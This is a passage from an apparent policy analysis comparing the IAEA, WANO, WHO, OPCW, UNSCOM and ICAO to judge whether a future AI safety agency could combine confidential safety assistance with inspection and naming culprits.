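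In September the Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council was unlikely to act, since Russia and China had voted against the resolution and can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In November an Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war was over and Iran's other conditions were met. He also suspected that the agency wanted to inspect the sites to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

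All of this clearly damaged inspection, but its effect on safety is harder to judge. During the bombing in June 2025, Iran's regulator kept reporting radiation levels to the agency, and the agency told other countries that nobody had reported an increase outside the sites. News coverage since then has been almost entirely about inspections, so it gives little evidence of whether the agency still advises Iran's regulator or the engineers at Bushehr.

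The bombed sites are also a safety problem, because their damaged tanks and pipes may contain toxic uranium compounds. A safety expert would want to know exactly what had broken, and an air force would want the same information before deciding whether to strike again. Iran therefore has a reason to keep out safety experts from any organisation, even one independent of the IAEA, as long as it fears that their findings might leak. In the reporting model, the loss *L* now includes another air raid, so even a small chance of a leak could outweigh the benefit of the experts' help.

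### Keeping the power on at Zaporizhzhia

The war in Ukraine provides evidence for combining the missions. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. In September Grossi led a team across the front line to reach it, and IAEA experts have been stationed there in rotation since. They report on cooling water, power lines and staffing, and the agency also verifies the plant's nuclear material. Two weeks after the team arrived, the Board called on Russia to stop all actions against the plant, and Russia still let the experts stay.

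The plant's six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling by electric pumps. In September 2025 the plant lost its last connection to the grid and had to run on emergency diesel generators for about a month. The IAEA negotiated a local ceasefire with both governments that let crews repair the damaged power lines, and it has since arranged more ceasefires for repairs.

Inspection may have contributed to the IAEA's standing with Ukraine. In October 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. Ukraine invited inspectors to three sites, and they found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. A credible inspectorate is valuable to a country facing a false accusation, and the reporting model leaves out this benefit. A safety agency without inspectors could have advised on diesel generators but would have had more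 trouble answering the accusation.

But Zaporizhzhia was an unusually favourable case. Both sides would suffer from a meltdown, so each had a strong reason to accept help. The experts also relied mainly on what they could see, not on what operators admitted. Even so, Russian forces delayed or refused the experts' access to some parts of the plant. Each side blames the other for attacks on the plant, and the agency has described the damage without saying who caused it. Its experts might have found it much harder to stay if their job had included identifying the attackers.

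### Why operators formed their own association

Nuclear operators already had the IAEA's plant reviews when they founded a separate organisation, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in 1989. Chernobyl had shown that an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against every other company's plants. It had also shown the danger of secrecy. The Soviet authorities had kept quiet about a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad, so the operators at Chernobyl had not learned from it. WANO linked operators in the Soviet bloc and the West while their governments still shared little.

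In a WANO review, a team of experienced staff from other operators, mostly foreign, spends a few weeks at the plant. They watch control-room shifts and maintenance work, interview staff and compare what they see with WANO's standards. They give the plant's managers a list of weaknesses. The operator writes a plan to fix them, and a smaller team returns about two years later to check. Members also send WANO incident reports, which it analyses and circulates to other members.

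WANO doesn't publish the reviews or send them to regulators. According to World Nuclear News' *Cooperation for the post-Fukushima era*, it organises them confidentially, as does the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a similar American body founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. An IAEA review, by contrast, starts with an invitation from a government, which receives the report and may publish it.

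The membership of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a point in favour of a separate safety body. Nearly every company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it, including the owner of Iran's Bushehr plant, so operators can examine one another's plants even when their governments barely speak to each other. WANO would struggle to get the same access if it also had to report treaty violations.

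But WANO's founding is weak evidence about the effect of safeguards inspectors. WANO keeps its findings from regulators, journalists and the public, who are not looking for secret weapons programmes, and operators have ordinary commercial reasons for this. A bad review could lead a regulator to close a plant, raise insurance costs or help opponents of nuclear power. These reasons would have been just as strong if the IAEA had never employed an inspector.

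Operators do accept some outside scrutiny, though. They let competitors and foreigners watch their staff for weeks and list their mistakes. They seem to care more about who reads the report than about who examines the plant. Access to reports is also the main difference between WANO and the IAEA proposals of 2011, which would have made review reports available to all the agency's member states. Developers might likewise avoid a separate AI safety agency, even one with no inspectors, if it published its findings or gave them to governments.

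Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good the reviews are. The company that owned Fukushima Daiichi was a member of WANO, but this did not prevent the accident there, when the plant was hit by a tsunami much higher than it was built to withstand. Before the accident, WANO's reviews concentrated on how people ran a plant and paid little attention to its design. Afterwards, WANO began to review every plant more often and added emergency planning and some aspects of design to its reviews.

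An association of operators may also lack the power to make a stubborn member improve. The American sociologist Joseph Rees described such a case in his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment that helped force out its leaders. Rees argued that INPO's influence depended partly on having a powerful regulator behind it. WANO has no international regulator behind it, because governments refused in 2011 to create anything like one, so the pressure its reviews exert depends largely on each country's regulator.

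## What happened when health and chemical weapons bodies were asked to find culprits?

Nuclear operators accept harsh reviews from foreign colleagues partly because the reviewers don't have to decide whether anyone broke a treaty. Health officials and chemical weapons experts can't always avoid that question. When people fall ill from a rare germ or a toxic gas, the cause may be natural, an accident or an attack, and the first doctors to arrive will see some of the evidence. The WHO leaves identifying attackers to others. The OPCW did the same for its first two decades, until its members gave it that job in 2018.

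### How the WHO stays out of investigations

Governments have to report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO whatever caused them. The WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005) define a disease as an illness that could significantly harm people, "irrespective of origin or source". A government that believes an event may be an international emergency has 24 hours to report it. It must also provide all relevant public health information about any unexpected or unusual event that might become such an emergency (Article 7, quoted in the Global Health and Human Rights Database). A health ministry that finds anthrax in a city has to tell the WHO about the patients, but it doesn't have to say whether somebody spread the disease on purpose.

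The negotiators deliberately left intent out of the Regulations. An earlier draft would have required governments to report suspected intentional releases, but some governments objected that this would draw the WHO into security policy. When the United States accepted the final text, it attached a statement that the duty to report covers natural, accidental and deliberate releases. The Regulations require the WHO to notify the IAEA at once if a report concerns that agency's work, but they have no such rule for referring reports of a suspected biological attack to investigators.

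The UN Secretary-General is responsible for investigating those attacks. The General Assembly established the mechanism for doing so in 1987 and the Security Council reaffirmed it the next year, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. Any member state can report an alleged attack, and the Secretary-General may then send a team to establish the facts. He has no permanent inspectors and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate.

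WHO's *Chemical and biological deliberate events* describes the organisation's role as part of the public health response. WHO officials have had practical reasons not to look for culprits as well. In the first days of an outbreak, doctors have to treat patients and trace their contacts whatever the cause, which is often still unknown. Governments might delay reporting an outbreak if they thought WHO would investigate them. In many wars, WHO staff also need permission to work on both sides.

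Under a 2011 agreement, the WHO gives technical support to the Secretary-General's investigators. This arrangement was first used in Syria in 2013, after the Syrian government requested an investigation of an attack near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels. Three WHO experts and nine from the OPCW joined a team under the Secretary-General's authority. They were already in Damascus when rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the suburb of Ghouta. The team confirmed the use of sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to name the attacker. The WHO kept its office in Damascus and continued to work with the health ministry. Lending experts evidently did the WHO little harm, though it might have had more trouble if the team had been able to blame the government.

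### Indonesia's influenza samples

Countries may refuse to cooperate even with a body that stays out of investigations. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's laboratory network. Scientists elsewhere needed the samples to track mutations and prepare vaccines. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and she expected that Indonesia could not afford it.

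This was mainly a dispute about benefits. In the reporting model, *b* was too small, because Indonesia supplied the samples and richer countries would get most of the vaccine. Suspicion also played a part. Supari complained that genetic data from the samples had gone to a database at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. In a 2008 book she suggested, without good evidence, that the United States might use such viruses to make biological weapons. Her complaints show that a government can worry about who will end up with its information even if the organisation collecting it has no security mission.

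The WHO's members took four years to negotiate a settlement that gave the countries supplying samples more in return. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of May 2011, governments share samples promptly, and companies that use the laboratory network pay about half its running costs. Vaccine makers that receive samples also promise the WHO a share of their products or other help in a pandemic. The same quarrel has since delayed the annex to the WHO's Pandemic Agreement of 2025 that covers sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. In July, WHO (2026) announced that its members had made progress on the annex but needed more talks to finish it.

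### A sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to offer hepatitis B vaccinations in the area, hoping to obtain DNA from the children in the house. Newspapers revealed the scheme in July, two months after American soldiers killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban used the story to argue that vaccination workers were spies.

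*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated the effect on routine childhood vaccination, including polio. It compared districts by how much vaccination rates changed between children born too early for the news to matter and those born later. In districts at the 90th percentile of support for Islamist parties, rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent relative to districts at the 10th percentile. The decline was larger for girls than for boys (Medical Xpress, 2021).

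The method assumes that the two kinds of district would otherwise have followed similar trends. It also measures a difference between districts, so it does not give the effect on Pakistan as a whole. The study cannot fully separate the effect of the revelation from that of the Taliban's propaganda, because the two came at the same time. In a summary of their work, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) suggested that groups with a motive to spread mistrust can magnify the effect of such an event.

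The consequences for polio control were serious, though harder to attribute to the CIA. In 2012 militant leaders banned polio vaccination in North and South Waziristan, demanding an end to American drone strikes. Gunmen began killing polio workers that December. Pakistan's polio cases rose from 58 in 2012 to 306 in 2014. The ruse made it easier to portray vaccinators as spies, but the drone strikes and the war would have caused trouble for vaccination even without it.

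The WHO's separation from security work offered no protection here, because the CIA had used a health campaign as cover without asking the WHO for anything. Only the CIA could prevent this from happening again, and in 2014 the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes in its operations. Even an AI safety agency with no inspectors could lose developers' trust in the same way if foreign intelligence officers posed as its reviewers.

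### The search for the origin of COVID-19

Asking how an accident happened can look like an accusation. In April 2020 the Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the origin of COVID-19. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving the WHO or another body powers like those of weapons inspectors, so that it could enter a country without waiting for consent. China denounced the call as political and soon imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing. The WHO never got the powers Morrison had suggested.

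China let in a team of international scientists in January 2021. They worked with Chinese colleagues and reported in March that an escape from a laboratory was "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined this possibility thoroughly enough. In July the WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, where doctors had found the first cases. China's deputy health minister rejected the plan and called it arrogant toward science.

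The WHO then set up a permanent advisory group on the origins of new pathogens. By 2026 the group had still not received the information it had requested about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, work done in the city's laboratories and biosafety conditions there, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026). *WHO wordplay on COVID origins* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) quotes at length a *Nature* article in which 23 of the group's 27 members found that most of the peer-reviewed evidence pointed to an animal origin but that nobody could be certain without more information. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes risky virus research, objected that they should not lean toward either answer while so much information was missing.

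A separate accident investigator would have faced the same resistance from China as the WHO did. A finding that a Chinese laboratory had caused the pandemic could bring lawsuits, sanctions and a loss of prestige, and the WHO could not stop other governments from imposing these penalties. This potential loss, *L* in the reporting model, was enormous, and the whole purpose of the inquiry was to publish the answer.

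Routine reporting seems to have been less affected. In November 2023 the WHO asked China about a rise in respiratory illness among children, and the next day Chinese officials held a teleconference with it and supplied data. They reported no new pathogen, so the answer did them little harm. China probably treats questions differently when they could expose it to blame.

The United States also kept information from the WHO. Its government officially supports the laboratory theory, and Tedros wrote to senior American officials asking for any intelligence they had. He had received none by February 2026, according to Space Daily's *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel*. Carnegie and Carson's argument predicts this, since the WHO was not built to protect secrets, though the officials may have had other motives. American withdrawal from the WHO had taken effect in January. The secretaries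 of state and health accused the WHO of having "obstructed" the sharing of critical information, which it denied. The WHO had avoided openly accusing China by staying out of investigations, but this did not satisfy the United States, which wanted a culprit.

### Why the OPCW took over attribution

Until June 2018 the OPCW could say whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who (UN News, 2018). To identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, the Security Council created a separate body in 2015, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, with staff from the UN and the OPCW. It held Syrian government forces responsible for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. In late 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate.

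Keeping the investigators separate had kept most of the quarrel out of the OPCW, but it also made them easy to abolish. Supporters of attribution turned to the OPCW because no country has a veto there. Britain and 11 other countries requested a special session in a letter of 29 May 2018 (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). Members were divided from the start and had to vote even on the agenda, which passed with 98 votes in favour (OPCW, 2018). They then defeated five amendments and adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to the arms control institute SIPRI. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

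Syria objected in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh* (2018) that the decision had no legal basis in the Chemical Weapons Convention and targeted one member for political reasons. Russia warned in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018) against politicising and dividing the organisation. India also voted against the proposal, although its *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (2018) said the country wanted to strengthen the Convention. Supporters relied on the part of the Convention that tells the conference of member states to promote the treaty's purpose and review compliance.

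The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, gives its staff different powers in Syria and elsewhere. In Syria, they must try to identify those responsible for attacks that the OPCW's fact-finding team has confirmed or judged likely, and they do not need the Syrian government's consent to make a finding. Elsewhere, the director general can provide experts to help identify attackers only if a government investigating an attack on its own territory asks for them. The decision also requires the staff to preserve their information and give it to UN investigators preparing criminal cases over Syria.

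### Naming the attackers in Syria

The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which had published five reports on seven attacks by January 2026, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026). The team looks for "reasonable grounds to believe" that a party was responsible, a lower standard than criminal courts require. The table lists its findings.

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Party held responsible |
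|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

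Bashar al-Assad's government never let this team into Syria, so the team had to rely on witnesses abroad, samples, satellite images and other evidence. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. Syria also stalled talks about gaps in its weapons declaration by refusing a visa to one of the OPCW's experts, but it let other OPCW staff inspect its main military research centre. It seems to have judged each visit separately, as Iran later did with the IAEA.

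Attribution can't have deprived the OPCW of much honest information from Assad's government, which had given it so little before. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, five years before the vote, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW's staff soon found the declaration was incomplete, and in 2025 they said Syria had deliberately left out many important parts of its programme.

Cooperation improved greatly after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The attribution team entered Syria for the first time in February 2025, and the OPCW opened an office there in October. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that the new government told the Security Council it had moved from "suspicion and manipulation" to partnership. cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* reported that in May 2026 experts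 found undeclared bombs, rockets and equipment, and thousands of pages of documents. Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs in August under OPCW verification, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026)). The bombs were unfilled, and 19 of the 26 known gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration were still open.

The new government is an unusual partner because it gains from proof of its predecessor's crimes, so we can't learn much from its cooperation about how a government would treat an agency that was accusing it. But the cooperation shows that an agency that names culprits can help the same country soon afterwards. By October 2026 Syria had regained its rights, according to the British government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

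### The end of consensus

OPCW members used to settle the budget by consensus before their annual conference. In November 2018 Russia refused to accept a budget that included money for attribution, and Russia and Iran forced a vote, the first in the organisation's history (Viet Nam News' *Russia warns of split in chemical arms body*). The budget passed by 99 votes to 27. Members also rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a Russian and Chinese plan for a group to scrutinise the new powers. The dispute spread to the conference that reviews the Chemical Weapons Convention about every five years, which for the first time failed to agree on a final document (Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*). The next review conference, in 2023, also failed to agree on one.

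Russia lost another vote on the budget in 2019. Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe* put the 2020 budget, which included money for the attribution team, at almost 71 million euros, 1.8 per cent more than the year before. The team's work continued, although its opponents had ended consensus.

The decision to name attackers was a direct cause of the budget fight, but relations with Russia were already bad. Russia had vetoed the renewal of the earlier investigators' mandate in 2017, and Britain had accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018. In April, two months before the vote on attribution, Dutch authorities caught four Russian spies trying to hack into the OPCW's computers. Without attribution, the OPCW might have kept its budget consensus for longer, but it would still have had to deal with Salisbury, where its experts confirmed which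 nerve agent the attackers had used.

Russia later lost influence in the organisation. It missed re-election to the 41-member Executive Council by one vote in 2023 and failed again in each of the next three years, receiving only 46 votes in November 2026, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*). The invasion of Ukraine probably explains more of this than attribution does. Without Russia, the Council agreed by consensus in October 2025 on a draft budget for the next two years. But a month later, China's chief delegate complained that members now tended to call for a vote by default (China Daily, 2025).

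### Did inspections and assistance continue?

In 2014 the OPCW's members set a target of 241 inspections a year at chemical factories that make or use substances with possible military uses. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), Fernando Arias, then the director general, said the pandemic had forced his staff to do fewer. They planned 200 inspections in 2025, 210 in 2026 and 241 again in 2027. He did not report that any government had closed its factories to inspectors because of attribution. No member has left the Convention since the vote, and the United States destroyed the world's last declared stockpile in July 2023.

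Routine work did have to compete for the staff's attention. SIPRI found that responding to allegations of chemical weapons use continued to dominate their agenda in 2019. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's prediction about an employee with several tasks, although the staff would have had to attend to a series of chemical attacks under any mandate.

The OPCW also continued to provide assistance. In the year before Arias spoke, it held 106 training and other capacity-building events for 2,591 participants. China, which had voted against attribution, helped it run a workshop in Shanghai on AI and chemical safety. Even Russia asked for technical help in July 2025, over what it called a reported intent to use chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia and the OPCW were still negotiating the terms in November. Russia may have wanted advice less than it wanted to put an accusation on the official agenda,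 but it evidently still saw some use in the organisation.

Most of this assistance requires little trust. An engineer can attend a course on detecting toxic gas without admitting that anything went wrong at home, and factory inspections are compulsory. The OPCW doesn't run a large confidential system for reporting accidents or near misses. Its record shows that an agency can name culprits and still provide training and carry out inspections, but it can't show whether companies would voluntarily report their mistakes to such an agency.

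In Ukraine, the OPCW has kept chemical analysis separate from investigation. Ukraine asked for three technical visits, and OPCW laboratories found CS, a tear gas that the Convention bans as a method of warfare, in samples from near the front line. Arias stressed that the visits were only meant to identify the chemicals. Establishing whether someone had used them as weapons, and who, would require a separate request under different rules. A government can thus get an analysis without starting an investigation, though the evidence may still lead to one. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, after Ukraine had published its own report blaming Russia.

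Within the OPCW's staff, however, the missions are now less separate. In June 2025 Arias created an Office of Special Missions to check Syria's declaration, establish whether attacks took place and identify the attackers. The same office coordinates the response when any member asks for help because of an alleged or threatened attack. This should make it easier to combine evidence, but a government asking for protection may now deal with the office that names culprits. It is too early to tell whether that discourages governments from asking.

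Lack of money is now a more immediate problem for the OPCW than politics. In November 2026 Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that all divisions would pause operations from 1 December because members were late in paying about 20 million euros, a quarter of the budget (TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026)). Arias had described the same problem a year earlier and said that major contributors were among those paying late, so the shortfall seems unlikely to be a protest by opponents of attribution.

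### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

Another way to protect cooperation is to give the most coercive work to a temporary body. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, long-range missiles and nuclear weapons programme. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle everything except the nuclear work, which it assigned to the IAEA. The IAEA formed an Action Team for Iraq, which reported to the Council through the agency's director general. Economic sanctions would remain until the inspectors were satisfied.

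UNSCOM had broad powers to search without notice and was very effective. It supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and uncovered much of a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied. But it had few staff or resources of its own. Governments lent it inspectors and paid their salaries, and the United States supplied a spy plane and much of the intelligence about where to look.

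For years, Iraq accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the accusation was partly true. US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to intercept Iraqi military communications, in part through equipment hidden in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras. Some of UNSCOM's leaders apparently did not know about this. Critics suspected that the information had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. After the bombing, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and the Security Council abolished it a year later. Iran made a similar accusation against the IAEA in 2025.

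Being separate from UNSCOM gave the IAEA some protection. When Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM in October 1998, it said the IAEA could continue monitoring if it worked independently. But Iraq may also have treated the two differently because it had more to gain from keeping the nuclear inspectors. The IAEA's Action Team had found no sign that Iraq still had the means to make nuclear weapons, while UNSCOM had many unanswered questions.

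The two bodies were also less separate than their legal status suggested. UNSCOM provided the IAEA with aircraft and other support and chose which undeclared sites it should visit. They had worked together from the beginning, and some of the suspicion fell on the IAEA too. In September 1991 Iraqi soldiers held a joint team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to hand over documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq accused the team's leader, David Kay, of working for the CIA, although he was an IAEA official. Both organisations withdrew before the bombing in December 1998, and the Action Team could not return until November 2002.

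From January 2000, Iraq did let IAEA inspectors back in once a year, but only to check the uranium it still held under its ordinary safeguards agreement. These short visits to declared material were far less intrusive than the searches by the IAEA's Action Team, which Iraq continued to keep out. The type of inspection therefore seems to have mattered more than which organisation carried it out.

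## How does ICAO keep safety and security under one roof?

ICAO, the civil aviation agency, sends two kinds of audit teams to the same governments. One checks how well a state prevents accidents, and the other checks how well it protects aircraft and airports from hijackers and saboteurs. Nearly every government has let both in. In nuclear inspections, by contrast, Iraq tolerated routine checks of declared uranium but kept out inspectors who wanted to search.

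ICAO is only a partial model for a combined AI agency, because "security" means something different in aviation. Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded ICAO, is about protecting civil aviation from unlawful interference, such as a hijacking or a bomb in a suitcase. The offender is usually a criminal or a terrorist, and the government is on the victims' side. If auditors find that an airport doesn't screen its cleaners, they report a weakness, and nobody accuses the state of an attack. The closest AI equivalent would be checking whether a developer protects its model weights from thieves.

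An AI agency with a security mission would treat governments as possible offenders. ICAO does so only rarely, when its Council, a governing body of elected member states, considers whether a government has itself attacked or diverted an aircraft. ICAO's audits therefore test something different from what the Council judges.

### Two audits of the same governments

ICAO started with voluntary safety assessments in the 1990s and kept the results confidential. It launched the current safety programme in 1999 and the security programme in 2002, according to an ICAO progress report (2025).

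In a safety audit, the government first answers questionnaires and assesses itself. ICAO's team then works through a long list of questions in eight areas, including legislation, pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. It might ask whether the regulator has enough qualified inspectors, or what the regulator does when an airline leaves a defect unrepaired. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. The government writes a plan to correct the problems, and ICAO later checks the evidence that they have been fixed, sometimes with another visit.

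A security audit covers both the national rules and what happens at airports, from bag screening to the locks on restricted areas. Auditors spent two weeks in Thailand in November 2025 and visited the immigration and customs authorities and the airports in Bangkok and Chiang Mai, according to Nation Thailand's *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand’s aviation security standards* (2025).

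The table compares the two programmes, with figures from ICAO's progress report for 2022 to 2024.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Member states audited since the start | 187 | 188 |
| Audits, 2022–2024 | 42 | 84 |
| Activities postponed at a state's request | 10 | 34 |
| Average score, end of 2024 | 67.7% | 72.0% for oversight; 70.7% for compliance with Annex 17 |
| What the public can see | Each state's results and any serious concerns | Global averages only |
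| What other governments can see | The same, and more detail | Two charts for each state, and whether it has a serious concern |
| Serious concerns unresolved, end of 2024 | Nine, in six named states | 24, in 11 unnamed states |

The safety average has probably risen slightly since then. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* put it at 68.67 per cent for the same three years, and Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025) gave 70.5 per cent in October 2025.

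Participation is wide. ICAO audited both China and the United States for security in 2023 and for safety in 2024, and both countries lend it safety experts on long assignments. Iran admitted safety auditors in 2022, two years after its forces shot down an airliner. Governments accept these audits even though the results can be embarrassing. Seventeen of the 42 safety audits lowered the state's score, by an average of 17 points.

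States were more likely to put off security audits than safety audits. ICAO received requests to postpone about 30 per cent of security audits. The equivalent figure for safety would be about 19 per cent, even if all ten postponed safety activities were audits. The report doesn't give governments' reasons. They may be more nervous about security auditors, and some may have been short of staff. In the safety programme, a government that keeps postponing now risks a formal demand for information and eventually a public warning.

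### Why ICAO publishes one set of results and guards the other

Safety results became public gradually. By mid-2008, every member state had agreed to let ICAO post its results online, although some released only a one-page chart, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Passengers and foreign regulators can use the results to decide which countries' airlines to trust. ICAO says it keeps security results confidential because they could help someone planning an attack.

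The two programmes also treat urgent dangers differently. When security auditors find one, they tell the government during the visit. If an ICAO committee confirms the problem, the government receives written details within 15 days of the final briefing and then has at most 15 more days to act. According to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*, if the government fails to act, ICAO tells all member states through a secure website that a serious concern exists, but not what it is. Between 2022 and 2024, states dealt with 17 such problems before ICAO issued a notice. That suggests the threat of limited disclosure is often enough to make governments act, though some might have fixed the problem anyway.

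ICAO makes serious safety concerns public, and other countries can act on them. In early 2015 ICAO auditors found that Thailand had not properly checked its airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO published a red flag against the country in June. The US aviation regulator lowered Thailand's safety rating in December, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. When auditors returned in 2025, the Thai regulator announced a preliminary score of 91 per cent for the areas it controls.

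This case shows that a safety body's findings can have severe consequences even if the body cannot punish anyone. It also shows why Thailand could not have gained much by hiding safety problems. Its aircraft landed every day in countries whose inspectors could examine them, so the chance of somebody discovering a concealed problem (*d* in the reporting model) was high. The Thai government also needed other regulators to trust its certificates.

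ICAO's confidentiality therefore protects airports from attackers, but doesn't stop its safety and security staff from sharing information. The safety and security audit programmes already share some software, and ICAO wants them to share more information. An AI incident-reporting system would depend on people volunteering their mistakes. Neither ICAO programme does, because auditors can check facts such as how many inspectors a regulator has.

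### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

ICAO relies more on candour when an aircraft crashes. Under Annex 13 to the Convention, accident investigations are only for preventing more accidents and must not apportion blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, so rival governments may have to work together on the same investigation.

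Annex 13 requires the investigation to be separate from any court case or disciplinary proceeding. It also restricts access to certain records, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, private medical information and the investigators' draft reports, so a pilot can tell an investigator about a mistake with some confidence that the interview won't be used in court. This protection goes further than that of the American reporting scheme run by NASA, which passes reports of accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

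The protection has several exceptions:

- A national authority, often a court, may release a protected record if it decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to this and future investigations. In 2015 a Scottish judge used this test to give prosecutors the cockpit recording from a helicopter crash that had killed four people. The pilots' union had objected.
- If investigators suspect sabotage, hijacking or another unlawful act, they must immediately inform the aviation security authorities. This is a referral rule, an exception to a firewall that says which facts must be passed on and to whom.
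- A country can notify ICAO that its own law differs from the Annex. The United States, for example, publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings.

Police and prosecutors can run their own investigation at the same time. Annex 13 limits their use of the safety investigators' files, but it gives pilots no immunity.

Many countries don't meet these standards. More than half of states lack the laws and structures needed to protect accident investigators from interference by courts and aviation regulators, according to ICAO's progress report. Accident investigation has the lowest average score of the eight safety areas, at 56 per cent. Only 38 per cent of states make sure serious incidents (roughly, near accidents) are investigated effectively, and fewer than 46 per cent make sure final reports come out within a year.

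Some failures are lapses in confidentiality. After a Germanwings airliner crashed in the French Alps in March 2015, an official leaked the contents of the cockpit recording to the *New York Times* within two days. A prosecutor then announced that the co-pilot had locked the captain out and deliberately flown into a mountain. Pilots' associations protested that the leak undermined the trust that safety investigations depend on. Even without the leak, the referral rule would have required the investigators to alert the authorities, but not the press.

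A more serious weakness is that a government may have to investigate itself. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied shooting it down for three days. Because the aircraft had crashed in Iran, Iran led the investigation, and it waited six months before sending the flight recorders to France to be read. In its final report, Iran blamed an operator who had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, complained that the report did not explain how the mistake could have happened.

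The countries of the victims later took their complaint to the ICAO Council. When the Council rejected Iran's objections to its jurisdiction, Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2025). Iran had admitted ICAO's safety auditors before the complaint reached the Council, so their visit doesn't show how Iran would have treated them afterwards.

### The Ryanair flight to Minsk

On 23 May 2021, Ryanair flight 4978 was crossing Belarus on its way from Athens to Vilnius. Air traffic controllers told the pilots there was a bomb on board and advised them to land in Minsk, and a Belarusian fighter jet took off. Nobody found a bomb. The Belarusian authorities arrested two passengers, the opposition journalist Roman Protasevich and his partner, Sofia Sapega.

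There had been no accident, so ICAO did not use Annex 13. The Council instead ordered its staff to establish the facts. In their first report, in January 2022, the staff concluded that the bomb threat was deliberately false but could not identify who was responsible. Belarus had supplied some documents, but investigators could not interview the controller who had handled the flight. Belarusian officials said he had not returned from his summer leave.

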